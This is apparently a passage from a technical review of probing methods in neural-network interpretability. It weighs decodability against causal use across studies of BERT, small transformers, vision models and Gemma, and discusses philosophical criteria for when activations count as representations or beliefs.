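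description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe.

Voita and Titov estimate this total in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next block of labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. The message is short if the probe can learn to predict the labels from the activations with few examples.

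Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy doesn't. On ELMo's input layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags needed 267 kilobits and the real ones 163, because the probe had to store the arbitrary pairings of words and tags. When Voita and Titov varied the design of the probe in ten ways, accuracy favoured the random tags in eight of them and description length in none.

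Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. In a part-of-speech test on another dataset, a probe's accuracy on the first layer after the input fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% with random weights, but the message grew from 209 to 273 kilobits. The message for the input layer was 483 kilobits, so even random layers made the tags easier to extract, because they mixed in the neighbouring words. The two codes usually agreed, but in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the untrained second layer did slightly better than the trained one under the variational code and much worse under the online code.

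Another approach measures information relative to what a decoder can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. With unlimited computing power, one could decrypt them, so they carry a great deal of mutual information about the enemy's plans, but someone without the key can predict almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

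H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y, given X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Here ∅ means that the predictor receives no input, so usable information is the improvement in prediction that X allows. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals mutual information. With a smaller family, I_V can differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, encrypting a message with a public key is easy and decrypting it without the private key is hard, so the plain text can carry usable information about the encrypted text but not the reverse. Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information reliably from a limited sample if the family is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors.

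Processing can increase usable information. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the subject is plural exactly when a and b differ. Together they carry the full 1 bit about the subject's number. But a linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than it would by giving "plural" a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. Now let the next layer contain the units c = max(0, a + b) and d = max(0, a + b − 1). The sum c − 2d is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, so a linear probe can extract the whole bit. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the layer didn't add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that such a step "can only make existing information more usable".

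The concept of usable information gives a reason to probe a network even when its activations carry no more information than the text. It also makes every result depend on the chosen family of decoders. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and they decline to say which family is correct.

### Why researchers use linear probes

Linear probes are the usual choice because each unit in a network also starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. If a weighted sum of a layer's values is enough to predict a property, a unit in the next layer could in principle extract that property in a single step. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists often call such information "explicit". They add that linear probes are also more practical because complex decoders can require prohibitive amounts of data.

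Linear decodability is sometimes too strict a test of what later layers can read. In the example with a and b, a linear probe finds nothing, yet one more layer of the network recovers everything. Baker and colleagues make the same point about brains, where single neurons can compute non-linear functions. For example, a linear probe for objects would fail on the retina's signals, but a brain with the right decoder can still use them.

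Probing can also be too permissive, because a probe's weights are trained to predict the label, whereas the next layer's weights are already fixed. Baker and colleagues point out that connections between neurons are sparse, so a property that is readable only from a weighted sum over a whole population may not be available to any one neuron. In an artificial network whose next layer computes f(Wh + b), the weights W may cancel out a direction v, so that Wv = 0. Moving the activation along v would then have no effect downstream, even if a probe could read the property from that direction. Researchers can test for this by removing the decoded information and seeing whether the output changes.

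### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks are now part of the standard advice on probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying a network's internals, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. It says high selectivity indicates that activations encode a property, a claim that needs qualifying because a linear probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's method and assigns each distinct word a random part of speech.

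Other researchers have adapted the controls to test for new shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The study includes a control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

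Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained linear probes on six Pythia language models of different sizes, using copies saved at various stages of training. At every size, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 when the model had completed 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that stage, the largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing (0.524). Xun then pushed the activations along the probes' directions. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, this affected the answers no more than pushes of the same size in random directions did. Xun cautions that a simple push at a single layer is a weak test, so the result doesn't show that more elaborate interventions would fail.

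### What a good result licenses

Suppose a linear probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, with a loss of L bits on held-out sentences of a certain kind. If the entropy of the subject's number is H bits, then, up to sampling error, the layer carries at least H − L bits about it on sentences of that kind, and a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract them. If the same probe does much worse on control labels, its success is unlikely to come from memorisation alone. If it also does much worse on an untrained copy of the network, training made the information easier to extract.

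This conclusion concerns a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the layer is about the subject's number. A probe could also use the number unit to predict the nearest noun's number with 74% accuracy. The conclusion also doesn't extend to the rest of the network. A probe takes its input from only one layer, so it would give the same result even if the later layers didn't use the information.

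## When decodable information goes unused

To test whether the information a probe finds affects the output, researchers alter the activation, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the new output with the original.

### Three ways to alter an activation

Suppose a probe has found a direction in one layer that separates plural subjects from singular ones. Let v be a vector of length 1 along that direction, so that h·v measures how far an activation h lies along it. For simple arithmetic, suppose h·v is always +2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones.

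An experimenter can remove the property by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Now h′·v is 0 for every sentence, so the direction no longer distinguishes plural from singular. If the network used this direction to choose between "is" and "are", it should now choose the wrong one more often.

The experimenter can also replace the value with another value c:

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v.

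With c = −2, this gives "The keys to the cabinet" the value of a singular subject. The network should then switch from "are" to "is" and otherwise behave normally, which is a more specific prediction. In a looser version, called steering, the experimenter adds a fixed amount along v regardless of the current value.

The third method, activation patching, doesn't need a probe. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and replaces the activation at "keys" in the first run with the activation at "key" from the second. If the output changes from "are" to "is", something in that activation affects the choice of verb. But the patch copies everything in the activation, including information about the word's spelling, so the change alone doesn't show that grammatical number was responsible.

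### Removing properties from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned removing a property from a model's activations into a general test of whether the model uses it. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often still find the property. They therefore train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

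This procedure can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which might do damage whatever those dimensions encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's final layer gave the right word about 94% of the time. These are the results for six properties, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
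|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet removing this information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. Part of speech was also easy to decode, but removing it hurt BERT's predictions much more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations shows little, because the procedure left only 30 dimensions, and keeping 30 random dimensions was almost as harmful.

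Probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage that removal caused, although six properties are too few to establish much. The kind of mistakes BERT made is better evidence of use. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed part-of-speech information (12 tags), accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect this mistake from a network that had lost information about part of speech.

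The phrase boundaries went unused only at the last layer, and only in the task shown in the table, where BERT could see the word it had to output. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers also hurt BERT's predictions more than removing them from the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process this information earlier and no longer need it by the last layer.

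### Grammatical number in BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) improved the test by choosing a task that requires the property. BERT receives a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies" with the verb hidden, and succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT was already known to do this well, so it must use the subject's number, and the experiment tests whether it gets that number from the directions that a linear probe finds.

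A linear probe could predict the grammatical number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. When Lasri and colleagues removed the directions the probe used, BERT's accuracy on the verbs fell. It fell most where the removal also made number hardest to decode from later layers.

They also found that BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs along different directions. Removing the verb directions from the subject's activation did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions at the position of the hidden verb. These removals also served as a control, because if the damage had come just from deleting part of an activation, removing these directions should have caused damage too.

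Lasri and colleagues then traced how the information moves through BERT. Removing number information from the subject affected the answer only up to layer 8 of 12, and removing it at the verb's position affected the answer only after layer 9, so this information had to reach the verb's position by about layer 8. Information moves between positions in a transformer through attention, which gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the others. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, but blocking all attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words.

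Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call decoding on its own "merely correlational" and cite this experiment as strong evidence that a model causally uses the information it encodes. The experiment does show that BERT relies on something along these directions. But removing them would have had much the same effect if, at the verb's position, they encoded which verb form is likely to come next, so the experiment doesn't settle what they represent.

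### Matching brackets

Nobody knows in advance which properties BERT needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets. In a string like ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. Two other quantities describe the structure. Depth is the number of brackets currently open (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string), and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms.

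Sharma and colleagues could decode the top of the stack, depth and distance, though the evidence for distance was weaker. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, and its predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

The researchers tested the top of the stack by blocking attention from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967, from nearly 1 to almost 0. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by only 0.014. They tested depth and distance by removing the probes' directions from the activations. Removing depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing the eight main dimensions of distance reduced accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random dimensions.

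Sharma and colleagues conclude that the top of the stack is used while depth and distance are mostly just decodable. However, they tested the top of the stack by cutting an attention link, and depth and distance by deleting directions. Deleting the direction from which a probe read the top of the stack did much less damage than cutting the link. By the test they applied to depth and distance, then, the top of the stack would look largely unused too.

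A further experiment suggests that the networks do use the probes' directions. A transformer sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the position that takes in information, with key vectors, computed at the positions it might take information from. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct opening bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from close to 1. They describe the directions as necessary but not sufficient for this step. They don't report results for deleting random directions from the queries and keys, so some of the fall may be general damage.

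The choice of measure also matters. The network needs only the top of the stack to choose the right type of closing bracket. Depth affects whether another bracket may open, because the strings have a maximum depth, but a score for matching pairs may not detect mistakes about this.

### Counting objects

The bracket networks held information that seemed to have little effect on the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found this and also the reverse. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, which it learned to do perfectly. The network divides each image into patches. At each of its 12 layers, it computes an activation for every patch and for an extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image.

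Huang and Chang took an image of two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B. In the copy, they replaced the activation of A's patch with the one from the original image. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's count changed from 1 to 2. Shape A is the same in both images, so the activation must have carried information about the rest of the original image. Yet linear probes trained on such activations in those layers predicted the count poorly.

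The results reversed in the final layers, where probes on the patches with shapes predicted the count with over 90% accuracy but swapping those patches' activations no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes could read the count from the CLS token in the middle layers, but swapping its activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

The final-layer result follows from the architecture. The classifier in a standard vision transformer uses only the CLS token, so the patch tokens can't affect the output after the last attention step. Information can remain in those tokens after the network has stopped using it, as Elazar and colleagues suspected happens with phrase boundaries in BERT.

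The middle-layer result is harder to interpret. The probes may have missed the count, since Huang and Chang trained them on 750 of their 1,000 images, which is not many for a linear probe on 768 values. But swaps with more shapes suggest the count really was imprecise in the middle layers. When the original image had three shapes and the altered copy had one, swapping in the remaining shape's activation from the original raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang propose that attention in these layers is still collecting partial information from the patches and writing it to the CLS token, but they call this account preliminary.

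### A truth probe in Gemma

A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the output with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and trained a probe on layer 20 to detect which statements were actually true. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

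They then broke the activations into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, here of 16,384:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is. If the probe's weights are w, its score is approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so a feature that lines up with w can strongly affect the score. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|. They also ranked them by how sensitive Gemma's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in fᵢ. The two rankings had little in common, with only 22 of the top 200 features appearing in both.

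Next, they removed sets of 16 features and counted how often Gemma's answer flipped. They also measured how much the probe's score changed:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive for the output | 5.4% | 6% |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 40% |
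| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. With 54 features from both rankings, the share of flipped answers rose to 27%. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and features high only in the probe ranking flipped 8.5%.

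These results don't show that the probe's direction was unused, since 18.1% of answers flipped when Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction. They also selected features by how much each contributes to the probe's score, which depends on the feature's activity as well as its alignment, and this set did nearly as well as the whole direction. The results matter for how to read a probe's weights, because a feature can align well with the probe and still be almost inactive on the inputs in question.

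The flips also don't show that Gemma was using information about truth. In one run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features drive the answer. But Gemma had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could change in that direction. The flip rate was 12% for "True" answers and 4% for "False" ones. Removing the features also lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. Removing features that encoded something like "answer True" would produce the same pattern.

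### Readable before causal

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun proposes that information in a network typically becomes readable early in training and begins to affect the output later, if at all. The probes on the Pythia models succeeded early in training, which supports the first half of this claim, but the second half has much less support.

Pushing along the probe's direction had a distinguishable effect in five of 48 cases, and chance alone would produce about two at the threshold Xun used. In four of the five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the push moved the output away from the right answer. The only helpful push was in the largest model at step 8,000, and its effect had gone by step 16,000. The experiment shows hardly any stage at which the information has become causal, so it is difficult to say that it becomes causal later.

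The test was also too noisy in the larger models to detect an effect of the size seen in the smaller ones. The biggest effect of a standard push in the study was 0.016 on the scale of the answer score, while the noise level was about 0.029 for the second-largest model and 0.033 for the largest. Xun reports these noise levels, as well as indeterminate results for both preregistered hypotheses and a repeat on two models from another family that counted as only a weak replication.

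### What an unchanged output shows

If an intervention doesn't change the network's output, the network might not use the information, or the intervention might have missed some of it. Suppose the subject's number is stored at two positions, as +1 for plural and −1 for singular at each, and the network chooses "are" whenever their sum is positive. Setting one value to 0 doesn't change the sign of the sum, so the output stays the same. An experimenter who tested one position at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, even though its choice depends entirely on them. Setting both to 0 makes the sum 0 in every sentence, so the output no longer depends on the subject's number.

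One of Sharma and colleagues' networks behaved much like this. In addition to the networks they trained on brackets, they trained four small transformers on simple sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking the attention link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent some of the information through the first layer, so they had to block the link in both layers to break it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of redundancy in Emu3, a much larger model that handles both images and text. Removing a direction from either an early or a late group of layers did almost the same damage across tasks, with a correlation of 0.97.

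The method of removal may also leave the property behind. In the earlier example, where the subject is plural exactly when units a and b differ, repeated linear probes would find nothing to remove, but the next layer could still work out whether the subject is plural. Something like this may have happened in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues used repeated linear probes to remove part-of-speech information (12 tags) from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it to within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. In some cases, probes predicted it better from a later layer than from the altered one.

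Networks may also compensate for the removal of information. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, subtracted the direction for a concept, such as an object, from the activations of models that describe images. The models stopped mentioning the concept, but the activations associated with it increased sharply. The reaction didn't prevent the output from changing here, but a similar one could hide the effect of a removal in other cases.

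A null result is therefore most informative when the intervention has been shown to remove the property everywhere later layers could get it, and when the same kind of intervention changes the output for some other property. Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries meets the second condition, because their method detected the use of part of speech. It meets the first only for information that linear probes can find.

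### What a changed output shows

A change in the output can come from damage unrelated to the property. Deleting 585 random directions from BERT's final layer lowered its word accuracy from 94% to 56%, and deleting two random dimensions from a bracket network's 64 lowered its accuracy by 0.197 on average. So researchers need to compare any effect with the effect of a random change of similar size. Deleting the same number of directions doesn't guarantee a similar size, because activations vary much more along some directions than others.

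Zhang and colleagues addressed this in Chameleon-7B, another model for text and images. They removed a direction that separates its activations for images from those for text, then gave it text-only problems. Accuracy on a task about following directions on a grid fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. In a further test across several layers, removing the direction lowered accuracy on the grid task by 15.2 points more than on the logical one. With other directions chosen to remove the same amount of activation, the difference was −1.9 points, which is within the noise. Removing the original direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model without training on images, lowered accuracy on the grid task by only 2 points. General damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

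A second problem is that removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, set up conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to learn only the features of the target property, and the probe still gave some weight to other features. To see why this matters, suppose an activation has two values: the subject's number and the number of the nearest noun, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. They usually agree, so a probe for the subject's number might learn the direction v = (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). For a sentence in which both are plural, h = (1, 1) and h·v = 1.4. Removal then gives

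h′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16).

Removing information about the subject has also deleted almost everything about the nearest noun. If the network chose its verbs based on the nearest noun, its output would change, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it used the subject. Elazar and colleagues tried to control for this by giving the removed tags back to BERT and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12-tag part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had deleted more than intended. Full recovery isn't conclusive either, since retraining could also repair other damage.

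The altered activation may also be one that the network never produces. In the example at the start, the value along v is always +2 or −2, so removal sets it to 0, which no sentence produces. Training did not determine how the later layers should respond to that value. Replacing +2 with −2 uses a value that does occur, but the rest of the activation may still fit a plural subject. Activation patching copies a complete activation from a real input, but it can still create a combination that never occurs, as when Huang and Chang put a patch from an image of two shapes into an image of one. The output may then depend on how the network handles an unfamiliar state, which is weak evidence of what it normally does.

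These problems are less serious when the intervention has a specific predicted effect. If changing a value from plural to singular makes a model switch from "are" to "is" and leaves its other predictions unchanged, random damage is a poor explanation, because it could alter the output in many ways and few of them would produce the correct verb for a singular subject. Tiwari and colleagues made a weaker check, that Gemma kept answering "True" or "False". This rules out gross disruption but not a general tendency toward one of the two answers.

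Predicted effects can still be too easy to obtain if experimenters can freely choose how to read the activations. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might implement and a mapping from parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables. They change a variable through the mapping and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so the test would succeed whatever the network does. Arbitrarily complex probes have a similar problem. Most researchers use linear mappings, which avoid the result, but this amounts to assuming in advance that the network encodes its information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled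 way to decide how much complexity to allow.

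## Criteria written for neural networks

What researchers can conclude from removing a property depends on which decoders the removal defeats and which other properties it disturbs. Harding built both points into a definition of representation for language models. It covers a network S performing a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The layers up to some point turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the remaining layers turn h(s) into an output. The pattern h(D), meaning the activations for all the task's inputs, represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

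- Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
- Use: S uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s.

Harding draws these criteria from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse, and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. The information criterion is met if researchers can find a successful probe for Z. The use criterion needs a more elaborate test.

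### Harding's test of use

The idea is to reduce what the later layers can read about Z, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, so Harding lets probes stand in for them. Let G be the set of probes that could plausibly resemble the later layers' way of decoding a property. An intervention a, which turns an activation h into a(h), has to meet two conditions:

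Ablate: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g for Z in G.

Control: KL(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every successful probe g′ in G for any other property.

H(g(h)) is the entropy of the probe's output probabilities, so the ablate condition requires every probe for Z to become less certain. The control condition requires probes for everything else to give roughly the same answers as before. The network uses the information about Z on an input if and only if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse by the task's measure.

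Suppose the number unit's high and low values are +1 and −1, and a good probe gives one answer 90% probability at either value. The entropy of its output is then 0.47 bits. Setting the unit to 0 makes a simple linear probe give each answer 50%, which raises the entropy to 1 bit and meets the ablate condition. Switching the unit from +1 to −1 doesn't meet it, because the probe then gives the opposite answer 90% and the entropy stays the same. Harding has a separate test for such changes, which she uses to detect misrepresentation.

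The control condition guards against interventions that remove one property but also disturb another. In Harding's example, BERT prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children [MASK] at us", and loses this preference after an intervention on grammatical number. If the intervention also damaged the activation's information about which words depend on which, that could explain the loss just as well.

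The number unit shows how hard this condition is to meet. It matches the number of the nearest noun in 74% of sentences, so a probe for that noun's number that used only this unit would assign the matching number a probability of 74% before the intervention and 50% after it. The divergence is 0.17 bits, not zero. If other units in the layer encode the nearest noun's number directly, a good probe would rely on those, and its output would barely change. If no intervention can separate the two properties, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

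The repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT goes further than these conditions require, because it continues until linear probes are as uncertain as possible, when any increase in uncertainty would be enough. It also fails the conditions by doing nothing to protect other properties. Harding suggests a gentler alternative, adjusting the activation by gradient descent with a loss that rewards changing the output of the probe for Z and penalises changing the outputs of the probes for other properties.

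### Which probes stand in for the later layers

Harding calls the choice of probes for G an open problem, but she suggests some constraints. If the later part of the network is linear, the probes should be linear too. Limits on a probe's size or rank might also matter, and at any given level of success the simplest probes are the best candidates. She reads Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a contribution to this problem, because a probe that can memorise a random tag for each word is a poor stand-in for the later layers, which presumably don't work that way.

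The test can fail if the probes in G are too weak or too powerful. Suppose again that a subject is plural exactly when units a and b differ, and that G contains only linear probes. No linear probe succeeds, so any intervention trivially meets the ablate condition. Taken literally, the test would then count any harm as use, provided the intervention didn't affect the other probes. Now suppose that G contains very powerful probes. They could decode the subject's number from whatever identifies the words in the sentence. To make them fail, the experimenter would have to erase the words, which would violate the control condition, so no intervention would qualify.

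Harding's set G therefore has to be neither too small nor too large, and there is no agreed way to find the right size. Sutter and colleagues ran into a similar problem in deciding how complex a mapping from activations to algorithms may be. Harding can explain why researchers disagree about simple probes. A low-rank linear probe may be the best tool for finding the layer where a property is easiest to extract, but it is a poor model of how the network decodes that property if the next layer does so non-linearly.

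Experimenters can only approximate the test. They can train several probes and treat them as a sample from G, and they can control for the properties used in rival explanations, but not for every property. Backup mechanisms and unusual activations can distort the result more when the intervention is in an early layer, so Harding suggests measuring the effect of such interventions on each later layer's predictions in turn. She accepts that this approach makes representation a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what one wants to explain.

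### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman sets out to say what a representation is, and only afterwards how to test for one. On his account, a system's internal state R represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables the system's robust z-related behaviour.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

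He claims that the conditions are jointly sufficient, and doesn't commit himself on whether they are necessary.

Yetman explains exploitability through behaviour, because information isn't a substance that a system could pick up and use. A system can exploit the information R carries about z if its z-related behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits R's content. For example, someone who can navigate by a map of Toronto can exploit the information it carries about the streets. If they could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry the same information and still have an effect, but that effect would have nothing to do with the streets.

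Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances, including circumstances the system never meets. Yetman uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A physical description would explain each route separately, while goals and spatial representations explain all of them at once. Yetman requires robustness rather than success because a person who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and the map is part of the reason. Harding's test checks for worse output, so it could miss the map's role, since taking the map away might improve this person's navigation. The map case is also part of Yetman's reason for doing without a misrepresentation criterion.

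The role condition excludes most of what a state correlates with. A driver's map, for example, correlates with the ink at the factory that printed it, but under this condition it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does relates to ink.

Yetman tests the first two conditions with small, simple probes. He argues that if a simple probe can decode a property, so can the larger network, just as an adult can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt if a child can. But this shows only that a network of that kind could learn to read the property. The weights of the actual next layer may cancel out the probe's direction. Whether the network "can" exploit the information then depends on whether "can" allows for further training, and Yetman leaves the analysis of "can" to the reader.

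He tests the behaviour and role conditions with interventions, and he is more demanding than Harding about the kind of damage they must cause. Removing part-of-speech information from a model should make it worse at handling parts of speech. If the model only starts confusing dogs with horses, the state doesn't represent part of speech in that context, although it may represent something about animals.

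### Whether representation is relative to a task

Yetman's main objection to Harding is that her criteria apply only relative to a task D. They can show that a pattern of activations represents Z for that task, but not that it does so for any other. By contrast, having a map of Toronto ought to explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman thinks this relativity does little harm in an experiment on a particular application, but that a general account of representation should avoid it.

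Landau and Keren raise the opposite worry. They ask whether it is coherent to assess a state's content apart from any task if that content depends on the state's function. They suggest that anyone claiming that networks converge on shared representations needs to consider what the activations do for the models in particular tasks.

Yetman's own account also depends on tasks, because it appeals to robustness. He discusses a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first, a shortcut that works on common test sets but fails on one designed to break it. Yetman concedes that whether this behaviour is robust depends on the task and the environment, but replies that all explanations depend on context to some extent, just as we would test how good someone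 is at making friends by introducing him to people rather than jellyfish.

The remaining difference between Harding's and Yetman's accounts is how much a claim predicts. On Harding's account, a finding about verb agreement need not extend to other tasks. If Yetman is right that the state represents number in general, it should also affect the model's choice between "it" and "they". An experimenter can check this by running Harding's test on that task, so her test can provide evidence for his more general claim.

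### Conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets more demanding criteria because it concerns belief, specifically whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine its output. It proposes four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. There is little point in attributing beliefs to a model unless true beliefs help explain why it performs well. The test has to use settled facts, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But true statements about settled facts are also easy to verify online, so a probe may detect that property instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found a failure of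 this sort in probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect true statements. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with each other. A model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the decoded belief. Experimenters can check this without knowing the facts. For example, a model shouldn't believe both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. But a probe can easily pass this test by accident. It could be detecting what most Westerners believe, which is also roughly coherent, instead of what the model believes.

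Uniformity requires the same method of decoding truth to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that this requirement serves the researcher, since a model might track truth piecemeal, but nobody could then read off what it believes about a new subject.

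The use criterion requires the state to play the role of a belief in producing the output. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this is easy to check for grammatical number, where changing the state from plural to singular should change the verb. Beliefs are harder to check, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its goals, and even a model trained to deceive would do better with accurate beliefs. In their example, a model has to recommend something to keep off the rain. If the experimenter pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use.

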